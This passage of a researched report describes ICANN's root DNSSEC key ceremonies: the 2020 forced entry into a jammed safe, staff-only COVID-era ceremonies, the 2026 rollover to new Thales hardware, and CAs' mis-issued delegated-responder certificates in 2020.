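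Davies's slides also list more ordinary worries. The locksmith was doing hard physical work and might become too tired to finish. A small group shut in a windowless room might start to quarrel, and the officers might have to fly home before the safe was open.

The two-person rule for the safe room added to the strain on staff, because an administrator and a witness had to be there with the locksmith for all 20 hours. The Register reports that staff guarded the site in rotating shifts and that ICANN paid for three extra nights in hotels.

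The 20 hours are a poor measure of how well the safe resists thieves. The locksmith had permission, the manufacturer's instructions and time, and was trying to keep the contents unharmed and the safe usable. A thief might accept far more damage and finish sooner, but would also have to deal with the alarms and the doors. The episode shows that a forced entry of this kind is slow and leaves obvious marks, which suits IANA's purposes. Davies says the design mainly guards against undetected access, because ICANN can replace the KSK if it knows that somebody has reached it.

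The ceremony took place on the Saturday evening. ICANN skipped some optional steps it had added to make use of the gathering. Retiring the old HSM may have been one of them, since IANA's record lists the signing as the only objective.

Davies counts the delay as four days, which fits the UTC calendar, where the ceremony began on 16 February. In California it was three.

### The time margin

ICANN had signed Verisign's keys for January to March at the previous quarter's ceremony, so neither Verisign nor any resolver had to contact El Segundo in February. Damas says this slack absorbed the delay.

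IANA's published schedule gives a closer estimate of the slack. The last of the quarter's nine signing slots began on 21 March, and its 21-day signature would have expired on about 11 April.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days before 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Planned ceremony | 49 |
| 15 February | Actual ceremony | 46 |
| 28 February | Latest date under IANA's current rule | 33 |
| 1 April | New quarter begins | 0 |
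| About 11 April | Last existing signature expires | −10 |
| 23 April | Next regular ceremony | −22 |

The repair took 3 of the 49 days. Under the current 33-day rule, ICANN would still have had 13 days left, though the limit may have been different in February because IANA changed its scheduling window in April 2020.

The last row shows why ICANN could not add the work to the next ceremony, planned for 23 April in Culpeper. The signatures would have expired by then, so ICANN would have had to hold that ceremony at least 12 days earlier, and in practice much earlier still.

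If the same lock had failed on 1 April, before the ceremony had taken place, a repair of the same length would have ended on 5 April, six days before the last signature expired. ICANN could also have prepared a session at Culpeper during the repair, so the jammed safe alone would probably not have caused an outage. The danger would have come from a second problem, such as officers being unable to travel, with no time left to work around it.

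That second problem came five weeks later, in the second half of March, when California told residents to stay at home because of the coronavirus and travel restrictions were spreading around the world. If fewer than three officers had been able to stay in February, and ICANN had called them back for late March, it would probably have faced a locked-down site and missing officers, with less than a month of valid signatures left. The decision to drill at once looks better in hindsight than it could have at the time.

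If the signatures had expired, even domains that don't use DNSSEC would have been affected. A resolver that can't verify the root's keys also can't verify the root's statement that a particular domain has no DNSSEC, so it rejects nearly every answer. Its users would have lost access to most websites as stored answers expired, while users of resolvers that don't check signatures would have noticed nothing. *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020) reports that ICANN's board used the quoted phrase in April to describe the consequences of missing a ceremony.

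That spring, ICANN considered returning the root zone to an unsigned state as a last resort, according to Davies's slides. Doing so alone would not have restored service, because a resolver with the root's trust anchor requires signatures and treats their absence as a sign of forgery. Resolver operators everywhere would also have had to remove the trust anchor or switch off signature checking.

Leaving spare time in the signing schedule is a cheaper safeguard than adding another site, and it covers faults that nobody has thought of. But the earlier ICANN signs, the longer it has to keep valid signatures for future use safe. Davies points out in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that with more sites, each would stand idle for longer, which gives equipment more time to decay unnoticed. Staff already open the safes at each site only about twice a year for signing.

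### Lost keys, a test run and a suspected break-in

Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2020) ran a misleading headline about DNSSEC temporarily losing its keys, although the article correctly described a broken lock and a few days without access. ICANN had not lost any keys. The HSMs were inside the locked safe, and the Culpeper site held more copies of the KSK.

According to other reports, staff discovered the fault during a routine test. The Register called it a test run, and Schneier's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020) quoted an article that said it was apparently a check on the system. A reader of Schneier's blog reasonably asked whether it was a weakness that staff could open the safes just to check them. Davies replied in the comments that the work was a planned lock replacement and that crypto officers were there as well as staff.

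The old lock failed before anyone could take it out, so the replacement did not cause the fault. Without the maintenance, the bolt would probably have stuck a day later, when the ceremony needed the safe open. Doing the maintenance first therefore gave staff an extra day to deal with the problem. Doing it a month earlier would have given them more time, but any officers who wanted to watch would have had to make another trip.

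Another reader had watched the public video of the November 2019 ceremony, seen staff struggle for some time to open a safe, and wondered why nobody had ordered a repair. Davies answered that the video showed a different lock, and that the one in El Segundo was already due for replacement. Because the sites take turns, the November safe was presumably in Culpeper. If a healthy lock of this kind regularly takes several attempts to open, staff are unlikely to notice when one begins to fail.

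IANA has published nothing to support a third reader's suspicion that somebody damaged the lock while trying to break in, and a discontinued lock can fail on its own. But tampering could not be ruled out from the fault alone, so the condition of the safe's contents mattered more than that of the lock.

### A scripted and filmed forced entry

IANA ran the drilling as an administrative ceremony, the fourth that week. The published record contains the annotated script and 15 video files, recorded by three cameras over two days. They total about 23 gigabytes, compared with less than 3 for the signing ceremony. Foley, IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced on 7 March, three weeks after the ceremony, that the materials were available (Foley, 2020).

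DigiNotar, by comparison, could not establish when its staff had last used a smart card. It also took weeks to admit to a break-in, whereas Davies announced the jammed lock the evening it happened. A jammed lock is much less embarrassing to admit, so the comparison is stronger evidence of better record keeping than of greater honesty.

IANA has a standard procedure for forcing open a safe, written for cases where the combination is lost. Staff force the safe open, check its contents, sign the logs, repair or replace the lock, and appoint new controllers if necessary. For the equipment safe, the 2022 version requires at least one ceremony administrator, one internal witness and one safe controller to be present. All three work for ICANN, and the procedure does not require a crypto officer or any other outsider to attend.

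The most valuable evidence comes at the second step, when staff check the safe's contents. If each HSM is in an intact bag with the number recorded at the last El Segundo ceremony, that is good evidence that nobody has handled the device since, whatever happened to the lock. The hours of drilling footage mainly show who was in the room and that nobody reached into the safe unobserved.

Even a complete failure to protect that safe would not have exposed the KSK directly, because the activation cards were in the other safe and the backups were encrypted.

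The record is a limited check on ICANN's own staff. IANA made the recordings and kept them for three weeks before publishing them, so outsiders have to trust that nobody altered them in between. IANA publishes a hash of the laptop's operating system with each ceremony, but it listed none for the Ceremony 40 videos. If it had published hashes of the video files on the night of 15 February, outsiders could have checked in March that they were seeing the same files. For any hours when the cameras were not running, outsiders also have to trust the staff who guarded the half-drilled safe. It helps that Damas and the other officers were present, because they have no reason to cover for ICANN, but they could not watch the safe for all of the 20 hours and the night between.

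ICANN's *SOC Audits Confirm Proper Controls in Place for IANA Functions* (2021) reports that an outside accounting firm, RSM, examined the management of the KSK from December 2019 to November 2020, which includes the safe failure, and found no exceptions. An exception is a control that did not work as the organisation had described it, which is different from a departure from a ceremony script. ICANN had a procedure for forcing safes, so the audit could find no exceptions even though a lock had broken. The result gives some assurance that staff kept to their controls during the drilling, though less than a dedicated investigation of those two days would.

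Davies said after the episode that IANA would revise its administrative ceremonies to make them more transparent. The published lists have since become easier to follow. The 2020 record identifies the four maintenance sessions only by number, so a reader has to open a script or a video to learn what happened in each. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56*, from 2025, labels its maintenance script "Safe 1 Maintenance" (Safe 1 is the equipment safe).

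## What happened when key holders could not travel and the hardware was discontinued?

ICANN had only just replaced the lock in El Segundo when the coronavirus stopped the crypto officers from travelling to its next ceremony, so in April 2020 ICANN's staff used the root KSK with no outsider in the room. Three years later the manufacturer of ICANN's HSMs left the business. ICANN had no way to move the KSK to another brand, so it had to make a new key and wait until resolvers around the world had it. ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026, three and a half years after it learned of the manufacturer's decision.

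### Four options for April 2020

The ceremony was due on 23 April in Culpeper. ICANN planned to sign Verisign's keys for July to September, install a new HSM and replace two crypto officers. It chooses officers from many countries to make collusion less likely, but their dispersal became a handicap once flights stopped. Davies called it "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such a threat.

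By the end of March, some of the people who had agreed to come had withdrawn, either for personal reasons or because of government or employer restrictions. Others could not get a flight. In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, a reply to a mailing list of DNS operators, Davies (2020) was not highly confident of reaching a quorum.

ICANN had designed both sites so that staff could hold a ceremony alone after a disaster, but according to Davies, nobody had clearly defined when they should do so. Within a few weeks, ICANN drew up a ranked list of options, with conditions for moving from each to the next. Its board approved the list on 16 April (ICANN, *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony*, 2020).

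| Option | Who takes part | Main weakness | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The normal quorum, in Culpeper on 23 April | International travel | The head of IANA lacks high confidence that it will go ahead |
| B | People based in the US, on another date | No spare crypto officer | ICANN's president lacks high confidence, or 8 May passes |
| C | Los Angeles staff, in El Segundo | No outside officers in the room | 19 June passes and the board agrees |
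| D | Nobody, because ICANN stops signing the root | Widespread outages | None, as this is the last resort |

Option B would have kept the outside officers. The ceremony needed three of the seven officers for Culpeper, and exactly three lived in the US, but only two of them could come on 23 April. ICANN would have had to find a date when all three could come, and an illness among them could still have stopped the ceremony.

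The signatures from the February ceremony would have expired on about 11 July, so choosing option D on 19 June would have left resolver operators three weeks to switch off signature checking.

ICANN's staff could have changed the procedures without the board, because an internal committee approves such changes. The committee had already revised the rules on 6 April to allow the emergency options. ICANN explained that it involved the board because the board usually makes major decisions about the KSK that could affect the wider internet, as it did for the first rollover. The staff also consulted the crypto officers, the outside auditor, Verisign and several mailing lists.

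The board voted only a week before the ceremony, and Davies had told DNS operators on 26 March that staff were concentrating on a ceremony without outside officers. The vote therefore did more to settle who was responsible for the decision than to choose between the options. But it was useful that ICANN had agreed on the conditions for stopping in advance, because a team that had spent weeks preparing option C might otherwise have been tempted to keep trying into July.

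### Keys by courier

ICANN moved the ceremony to El Segundo because its staff lived nearby, which meant relying on the El Segundo officers instead of the Culpeper ones. The staff needed to open at least three of the officers' seven boxes, either by drilling them or by asking the officers for their keys.

Davies presented both methods to the DNS operators. Sergey Myasoedov replied that using the cards without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the system of outside officers (Myasoedov 2020, with Davies's full proposal below the objection). ICANN decided to ask the officers for their keys. This partly met the objection, because an officer who thought the plan unsafe could refuse to send a key, whereas ICANN could drill a box without its holder's consent.

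Four officers, one more than the quorum, each sent their key to a different member of staff in the Los Angeles area. According to IANA's description, quoted in The Register, the officers wrapped the keys in opaque material and sealed them in tamper-evident bags, which were to stay closed until the ceremony so that each officer could check their key on screen. The opaque wrapping matters because a good photograph can be enough to copy a key. Afterwards, four members of staff were to courier the keys back separately.

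Seven people were in the facility on 23 April, all staff of ICANN or its affiliate that runs IANA. They wore protective clothing, and IANA needed a special waiver to enter the building. The officers and others who normally have a role joined a private video call and could interrupt. The auditor also watched online, as did a larger public audience than usual.

ICANN dropped everything that could wait, including the new HSM and the replacement of the two officers, and generated nine months of signatures instead of three. The board's plan had provided for at least two quarters, and ICANN settled on three after consulting the officers. The extra signing took very little time. In IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020), the timestamps in the file names of the three signing logs span about 12 minutes.

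### What the staff-only ceremony weakened

The HSM still required three cards, so the quorum was formally intact. Under the simplified model of collusion used for the normal ceremony, the arrangement even looks stronger. If each person had a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance of at least three being dishonest would be about 1 in 2,100 among the four stand-ins, compared with 1 in 270 among the seven officers. But the model assumes that people act independently, and the stand-ins all worked for the same organisation as everyone else in the room.

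Roles were probably less strictly separated as well. ICANN's current rules call for six staff in separate roles at a signing, so adding four stand-ins would make ten people. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that some roles moved online. Some of the seven may also have done two jobs.

Until the keys went back, ICANN's staff held everything they needed to activate the KSK. They could open the boxes with the keys, without leaving the drilling damage that an officer would notice. The main obstacles to using the KSK secretly were the bags, the doors and the cameras, all of which ICANN's staff managed.

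Watching remotely made up for some of this. An officer on the call could object before the HSM signed anything, and the recordings and logs went online as usual. But officers on a video call could not handle the bag, turn the key or look around the room, and they saw only what ICANN's cameras showed. The officers, the auditor and the public all relied on pictures from the same source. ICANN acknowledged that the arrangement might dilute trust, and promised to follow its audit standards and to let viewers raise questions.

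The signatures made in advance carried a different risk. To exploit one, a thief would also have needed the matching private ZSK. With both, the thief could have signed a false root zone for as long as the signature was valid, and ICANN could not have withdrawn the signature. Verisign's requests in April contained the public keys for January to March 2021, so it must already have created the private keys. Those had to stay secret for more than eight months before their first use, compared with about seven weeks for an ordinary ceremony.

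ICANN reduced this danger by holding the signatures and releasing them to Verisign one quarter at a time. A thief who stole a future ZSK from Verisign would also have had to steal its signature from ICANN to use it. On 16 November, 207 days after the ceremony, Pavez (2020), a key manager at IANA, announced that ICANN had sent Verisign the last set.

Storing signatures in advance was probably a good choice. Otherwise ICANN would have had to try to hold ceremonies in August and November, without being able to count on either, and missing one would have been far more damaging than storing the signatures for a long time.

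### The return to normal

The pandemic outlasted the nine months. ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* (2020) shows that the board renewed the emergency plans in December 2020. Pavez announced another ceremony in El Segundo for 11 February 2021, with seven local staff taking part and three more quarters to sign.

ICANN took its first step back toward normal ceremonies on 14 October 2021, when it returned to Culpeper and signed for a single quarter with minimal in-person attendance, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 43* (2021). Attendance was again minimal on 16 February 2022, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 44* (2022), and still reduced that November, according to its *Root KSK Ceremony 47* (2022). IANA attached no note about reduced attendance to the ceremony of 1 February 2023.

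Between April 2020 and October 2021 ICANN therefore held three signing ceremonies instead of the usual seven. Each skipped ceremony was also a missed chance for officers to inspect their boxes and bags. Culpeper had apparently last hosted a signing in November 2019, so its officers went nearly two years without that chance. ICANN had also planned to install an HSM in Culpeper in April 2020. The next one it introduced there, which may have been the same unit, arrived 18 months later.

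### The manufacturer leaves the business

On 13 April 2023, IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* announced that the manufacturer of the Keyper, the HSM that IANA used, would stop making it and had no successor product. IANA had chosen the Keyper partly because it was the only suitable device certified to level 4, the highest level of the American standard FIPS 140-2.

A Keyper can transfer its keys to another Keyper through an encrypted backup, but it cannot export them in a form that another manufacturer's device will accept. This restriction makes theft harder. It also meant that ICANN's two sites on opposite coasts, multiple HSMs, encrypted backups and seven recovery shares spread around the world were all useless without a working Keyper.

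The existing Keyper devices still worked, so there was no immediate danger. IANA bought spares, looked into fitting new batteries, and aimed to keep the Keypers usable for at least five more years. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* considered keeping them longer but rejected the idea because the manufacturer's support was expected to end. ICANN couldn't move the old key to new hardware, so replacing the HSMs also required a new key.

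IANA announced that the hardware was being discontinued a month after saying it would create the next KSK in April, for use from about 2025 to 2029. It still created the key, at a ceremony in Culpeper on 27 April, two weeks after the discontinuation announcement. It reasoned that it would have fewer options later without this key. If the search for a new HSM had taken a long time, ICANN would at least have had a successor to the old key.

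Later in 2023 staff prepared to copy the key, KSK-2023, to El Segundo. But IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans for the Root Zone* explained that IANA would not yet add the key to the file from which software makers take the root's trust anchors. Otherwise resolver operators would have had to adopt a key locked inside discontinued devices, then adopt another soon afterwards. IANA kept KSK-2023 as a fallback and never used it. Little effort was wasted, since only ICANN's staff and volunteers had worked on the key.

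The same decision affected Verisign, which had to look for a replacement suited to a key that stays online.

### A lower certification level

ICANN wanted an HSM that could sit without power for long periods, fit in the existing safe and keep usage logs. After a first round, it tested devices from Thales and Utimaco and found both suitable. It chose the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 because the device's own display lets people in the room see what it is doing, and because it backs up to a second, dedicated HSM.

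The Luna was being certified to level 3 of FIPS 140-3, but ICANN's rules required level 4 of the previous version, so ICANN had to change them before it could create the key. The certificate was still pending in February 2024, and ICANN decided that it could create the key as long as the certificate arrived before the key went into use.

ICANN sees active tamper monitoring as the main feature that sets level 4 devices apart. They watch for intrusion even when switched off, and erase their keys if someone breaks into the case. This needs constant power, so the battery is a single point of failure, and a flat battery could erase the keys. ICANN also argued that it would respond the same way if anyone gained physical access to the HSMs, whatever the devices' level, so it added no further safeguards.

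That argument is good for a break-in that ICANN knows about, since it would replace the key in any case. It is weaker for a break-in that nobody notices, which is the threat ICANN says it mainly designs against. If a device erases itself, the staff find out at the next ceremony that something happened. With the Luna, ICANN would rely more on the bags, alarms and cameras to detect a break-in. The choice is still defensible for a device that stays in a safe most of the time, where a dead battery might go unnoticed for months.

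With the Keypers, each site had its own set of activation cards. The Luna uses one secret for both activation and backup, so the cards at Culpeper and El Segundo are identical, and cards stolen from one site would work on the HSMs at the other. ICANN accepted this because each officer's physical key still opens a box at only one site.

ICANN planned to create KSK-2024 in Culpeper in the second quarter of 2024 and copy it to El Segundo in the third. Because staff had to produce all the sets of cards in one sequence, the plan required every Culpeper officer and every recovery key share holder to attend in person, which would not have been possible in 2020.

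### How resolvers learn a new key

KSK-2024 appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, 21 months before ICANN signed with it, to give resolvers time to learn it.

Most resolver software adopts a new root key automatically. The operator of the root publishes the new key next to the old one, and the old key signs the whole set. A resolver adds the new key to its trust anchors only after seeing it in every properly signed set it receives for 30 days. If a signed set arrives without the new key, the resolver drops the key and starts again. The wait protects against somebody who steals the old key and uses it to sign in a key of their own. The real root zone would not contain the thief's key, so the thief would have to feed a resolver only forged sets for the full 30 days.

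The method fails for a resolver that is switched off for a long time, cannot save the new key, or runs on a device whose manufacturer built the old key into its software. These resolvers need a software update or an attentive operator.

ICANN cannot see the settings of other people's resolvers. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) describes one source of evidence, a signal in which some resolvers list identifiers of the keys they trust when they query the root servers. The signal covers only resolvers whose software sends it, and it does not show how many people use each resolver, so a forgotten test machine counts as much as a national provider's resolver.

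This uncertainty led ICANN to postpone the first rollover by a year. It had intended to switch to KSK-2017 on 11 October 2017, but the signals suggested that too many resolvers knew only the original key. The switch on 11 October 2018 caused few problems, and operators fixed those quickly. The measurements had apparently overstated the problem, but nobody could have been sure of that in 2017, and waiting did little harm because ICANN had no reason to think that anyone had stolen the old key.

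In an emergency such as the theft of the KSK, ICANN could not rely on the stolen key to introduce its replacement, and a 30-day wait would be far too long.

For the second rollover, ICANN could compare the signals with those from 2018. Verisign's *2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) shows trust in KSK-2024 rising sharply after 10 February 2025, exactly 30 days after the key first appeared. By July 2026 more than 95% of the reporting resolvers trusted the key, and ICANN noted that the curve nearly matched the one before the successful switch in 2018. This match is better evidence than the percentage alone, because the same noise should affect both curves.

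The signals also revealed some very neglected resolvers. About 3.5% of the sources still listed the original key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019.

During those months most reporting resolvers trusted two root keys, held in different makes of HSM. This was close to the standby key Davies had suggested after the 2020 ceremony, a second trust anchor ready for use if the first became unavailable. The second key would have been valuable if the Keypers had failed early, but it would have helped much less in a pandemic or an earthquake, because both keys were in the same buildings and needed the same kind of quorum. Davies had warned that a standby key should not be vulnerable to the same events as the main one.

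### The switch of 11 October 2026

On 11 October the root zone began to carry a key set signed only by KSK-2024. Resolvers that checked signatures but did not trust the new key would fail once their stored copy of the old set expired, which could take up to two days. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found on the Monday morning that Google's public resolver was still giving out a stored copy signed by the old key.

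Domain Brief found isolated failures but no major disruption, and by Tuesday morning nobody had reported a problem on the main mailing list for DNS operators. An administrator on a forum for the e-mail software Zimbra reported that servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains and that e-mail had been held up since Sunday. An owner of an ASUS router wrote that its firmware had only the old key, so name lookups failed whenever signature checking was on.

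Such reports are a poor guide to how many users were affected. Some people complain when their connection stops working, but many would switch to another resolver or turn off signature checking instead. Turning off checking restores the connection but removes the protection the key provides, and a count of outages would miss that loss.

The table shows the four keys that ICANN has created for the root so far.

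| Key | HSM | In use | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSK-2010 | Keyper | July 2010 to October 2018 | Revoked in 2019 |
| KSK-2017 | Keyper | October 2018 to October 2026 | Revocation due on 11 January 2027 |
| KSK-2023 | Keyper | Never | Destruction planned for 2027 |
| KSK-2024 | Thales Luna | Since October 2026 | Retirement planned for 2029 |

To revoke KSK-2017, ICANN will publish it marked for removal by resolvers, and KSK-2017 must itself sign the key set that contains it. ICANN therefore had to keep at least one Keyper working after the switch.

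ICANN had already begun to get rid of its other HSMs. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) lists the destruction of two of them, 5W and 6W, as an objective of the ceremony in El Segundo on 12 August 2026, two months before the switch. ICANN had introduced 6W only in February 2022, according to IANA. Destroying a device does not destroy the key while other copies exist. In 2024, ICANN planned to destroy KSK-2017, KSK-2023 and the remaining Keypers in Culpeper in the second quarter of 2027 and in El Segundo in the third.

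Destroying a private key is still worthwhile after the key is revoked, because some resolvers will continue to trust it and would accept signatures made by anyone who stole it. Seven years after KSK-2010 was revoked, 3.5% of sources still listed it, so some resolvers will probably trust KSK-2017 long after its revocation.

ICANN intends to replace the KSK every three years, and the next replacement will also switch the signature algorithm from RSA to ECDSA. Domain Brief reports that ICANN put a proposal out for discussion in February 2026 and plans to carry it out unchanged, creating an ECDSA key in 2027 and retiring the current RSA key in 2029. An ECDSA signature of the usual size takes 64 bytes, compared with 256 for the root's RSA signatures, which keeps DNS answers small. ICANN kept the same algorithm in the 2026 rollover, when it was already changing the hardware. The Luna supports ECDSA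 in its certified mode, so this time ICANN should be able to change the key without changing the HSM.

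## Do scripts, recordings and outside witnesses catch errors and misconduct?

Key ceremonies are meant to guard against mistakes, theft and loss of confidence. The objection to ICANN's staff-only ceremony in 2020 was that it would damage confidence in the root KSK, not that it would let a mistake or theft through. The public record contains many mistakes and almost no known misconduct. The mistakes suggest that scripts and witnesses are good at catching departures from a plan but poor at catching flaws in the plan itself.

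### Exceptions at the root ceremonies

A root key ceremony offers many chances for small departures from its script. *Root Zone KSK ceremony* (Filip, 2023), a set of slides for a Czech network operators' meeting, gives the script's length as 54 pages for the May 2022 ceremony and 44 pages for the April 2023 ceremony, which took three and a half hours. Filip, a crypto officer at Culpeper, also notes that the participants record every small detail, including each exception.

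Exceptions are common. Hugo Salgado, another Culpeper officer, wrote that the April 2025 ceremony was the first with no exceptions since Salgado took up the role two years earlier (Salgado (2025), in *DNS Root Key Signing Key Ceremony 57*). Salgado's first ceremony was on 27 April 2023, according to NIC Chile (2023), the registry for .cl. The two sites take turns, so Culpeper had hosted four ceremonies, including that one, before April 2025. If Salgado means the ceremonies at Culpeper, all four had at least one exception.

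It is harder to say how serious the exceptions were. IANA publishes the annotated script of each ceremony, which includes the exceptions, but no running total. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 57* (2025), *Root KSK Ceremony 58* (2025) and *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) list the script, camera footage and logs, but not the number of exceptions. Anyone who wants to know whether exceptions are becoming rarer or more serious has to go through the scripts one at a time. A short public table of exceptions would take IANA very little work.

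The few exceptions that officers have described in public are minor. Kolkman mentioned two at the 23rd ceremony and had no concerns about either. At the 25th, in 2016, the only exception was that a different person acted as ceremony administrator, according to an Internet Society post. A substitute in that role could matter because the administrator holds the guard key to the deposit boxes. Recording the change let others check that the substitute was entitled to act.

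Given what officers have reported, a run of ceremonies with exceptions seems more likely to mean that staff write down things other organisations would ignore than that they are careless. However, a serious exception is easier to overlook among trivial ones, and ICANN's own administrator decides on the day how to deal with it.

ICANN also does some of the riskier work outside the signing sessions. The materials for the February and April 2025 ceremonies include a separate script and footage for testing the ceremony laptop, and the February 2026 materials include the same for testing an HSM. eMudhra, by contrast, rehearsed its key transfer on the real keys during the ceremony that was meant to certify them, and the rehearsal replaced them with weak ones.

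### What the recordings are good for

Recordings are most useful once someone knows that something went wrong. In the incidents described so far, nobody discovered the fault by watching a video.

The footage is long and mostly uneventful. IANA published about 5.5 gigabytes from three cameras for the April 2025 ceremony. It lists fewer cameras for maintenance, with two for most recent sessions on the safes and only one for the July 2025 session in which staff programmed a safe lock. Nobody activates an HSM at these sessions, but staff do change the locks that protect the HSMs.

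Recordings also need to be published before anyone has had much chance to alter them. *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 57 Materials* (Foley, 2025) announced the files from the April 2025 ceremony a week after it took place, compared with three weeks for the ceremony that followed the jammed safe. The live broadcast is another safeguard, because a viewer who saves it can later compare it with the official footage. CAs have to either film the creation of a root key or have an auditor witness it, but they don't have to publish the film, so only the CA and its auditor are likely to see it.

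A written record can serve the same purpose as video and costs much less. If DigiNotar had kept a dated list of each use of its smart cards, it might have been able to show that some of its keys had not been misused.

### Issuing certificates with a power nobody intended

A fault that came to light in July 2020 is the best available test of whether controlled signing catches a mistake in the plan itself. It involved the status services browsers use to check whether a CA has revoked a certificate.

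The answer to such a question is signed, either with the CA key that signed the certificate or with a separate key, known as a delegated responder, that the CA has authorised. The CA authorises this key by giving it a certificate marked for "OCSP signing", after the protocol used for these checks. Under the protocol's standard, a key with this mark can sign answers about any certificate from the same issuer.

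Many CAs had put the mark in the certificates of their issuing keys, thinking that there it only limited the kinds of certificate the key could sign. On that reading, an issuing key needed the mark in order to certify a delegated responder. The CA/Browser Forum's rules seemed to support this, since they described such lists of purposes as a way to "further protect relying parties". But the standard made no exception for issuing certificates, so each of these keys could also sign statements that its siblings, the other certificates signed by the same root or parent key, had not been revoked.

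Suppose a root has certified issuing keys A and B, and A's certificate has the mark. If a thief steals B and the CA revokes B's certificate, whoever controls A can still sign a statement that B's certificate is valid, and a browser may accept it. Revoking A's certificate as well does not solve the problem, because that person can sign the same statement about A's certificate.

Ryan Sleevi, a Google engineer, reported the fault on Mozilla's mailing list for CAs on 1 July. Sleevi (2020), in *The curious case of the Dangerous Delegated Responder Cert*, counted about 293 affected certificates in one public database and 276 in another. Rob Stradling of Sectigo repeated the search that found 293, got the same result and published the list. A newsletter at the end of the month put the number at over 200 (Böck, 2020, *Intermediate certificates with OCSP capability cause trouble*). These figures are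 approximate because some issuing certificates for e-mail and other uses appear in no public database.

Sleevi opened incident records for 14 CAs, including GlobalSign, DigiCert and the Dutch government's certificate scheme. CAs had already revoked more than a third of the certificates, but apparently no one had reported the danger.

### How the certificates got through

Every certificate that Sleevi examined appeared to be meant for an issuing key, so somebody had used a root key or another high-level key to sign it. The rules require an authorised person to give a deliberate command each time a root key signs. These signatures were among the most carefully controlled that CAs make, yet most of the faulty certificates dated from 2013 or later, so the mistake had repeatedly gone uncaught for seven years.

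HARICA, a Greek CA that serves universities, had 39 of these certificates, by its own account in the public incident record, *HARICA* (Sleevi, 2020). It ran all the issuing keys itself, kept them in HSMs and had outside auditors examine them without gaps. It had added the mark deliberately because it believed the restriction would make the certificates safer, so a witness at any of its signings would have seen the staff produce the certificate they intended.

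The error was not obvious to specialists either. Sleevi admitted having once made a similar mistake and learned better from someone else. In a September 2019 discussion on the same mailing list, mozilla-dev-security-policy (2019), ten months before the report, one participant wrote that policy did not forbid the mark in certain issuing certificates, and another had thought it belonged only in the responder's own certificate. HARICA followed a later discussion, in November, and considered it inconclusive. Mozilla's *Firmaprofesional* records a Spanish CA's complaint that the technical standard was clear but the industry's rules were less so.

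Some of the commercial software also gave CAs a reason to add the mark where it didn't belong. Programs that check whether each certificate in a chain permits a given use could reject a delegated responder if the certificate above it lacked the mark. DigiCert (2020) explained that leaving the mark out was still correct, and that a CA might have to work around its own software to do so.

A CA could have complied with the rules in a way that made matters worse. A responder's certificate must also contain an entry that exempts the responder itself from browsers' status checks, and the formal violation was that the 293 certificates lacked this entry. Adding it to new versions of the certificates would have passed a checklist review. Tim Hollebeek of DigiCert warned against this because it would have left the dangerous power in place and made the certificates, which last for years, practically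 impossible to revoke.

This largely supports the view that witnesses check whether people followed the script and not whether the script was right. However, a witness who knew the status standard well and had the proposed certificate on paper could have objected. Experts can also examine a script before the ceremony if they get to see it. Before the 29th root ceremony, ICANN circulated a copy with the changes marked in yellow. ICANN's *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 29 Changes* lists them. Most corrected typing errors and formatting, but one added a small program to calculate and compare the hashes of the memory sticks. Its source code was public, so an outsider could have found a fault in it days before the ceremony.

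Errors are also easier to catch with the root KSK than with a CA's root. The KSK signs the same kind of file every quarter, and resolvers around the world start checking the result as soon as Verisign publishes it, so a wrong signature would soon cause failures. If a CA's root signs an issuing certificate that grants an unwanted power, nothing fails until somebody uses that power.

### Revoking the certificates and destroying the keys

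The rules gave CAs seven days to revoke the certificates. Sleevi argued that CAs should also destroy the keys in front of witnesses, because anyone holding a key could still use it to sign a statement that its own certificate was valid.

Several CAs objected. Pedro Fuentes, whose CA had issued one of the certificates, asked whether a CA could keep the key and issue a new certificate for it without the mark. Sleevi replied that the old certificate would still be in circulation, so the key could still be used to sign an answer saying that certificate was valid.

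Fuentes had a stronger argument about motive. A company that runs both the root and the issuing key has much easier ways to cheat than reviving its own revoked certificates. DigiCert likewise saw no security impact when the same organisation controlled both. That is true of deliberate cheating by the CA, but Sleevi was concerned with what browser makers could know. After a CA revokes an issuing certificate, browser makers stop looking for mistakes in the certificates beneath it, and they cannot see whether its key is unused in an HSM or in someone else's hands. Root CAs had lied on the same mailing list before, and Sleevi did not see how "just trust us" could be better than something outsiders could verify.

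The danger was greater when another company held the key. DigiCert had certified an issuing key that Microsoft ran, and the mark let Microsoft answer for every certificate under one of DigiCert's roots. Hollebeek said DigiCert would first replace keys held by third parties or outside its main data centres, and had scheduled several key ceremonies over the holiday weekend.

GlobalSign had to deal with more than 60 issuing CAs. Its timeline in Sleevi, in *GlobalSign*, shows why the seven-day deadline was so hard to meet:

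| Date in July 2020 | What GlobalSign did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Learned of the fault, within 40 minutes of Sleevi's message |
| 5 | Created new issuing keys in a two-hour ceremony |
| 8 | Revoked 6 issuing certificates |
| 11 | Revoked 7 more, after a 72-hour delay |
| 15 | Approved a plan for the rest |

GlobalSign started with hierarchies that about a million live certificates depended on, mostly certificates for e-mail and identifying users. It had moved roughly 800,000 of them by 8 July. It delayed the next batch because Kyushu Electric Power, a Japanese electricity company, was restoring services after floods and needed three more days to replace its certificates.

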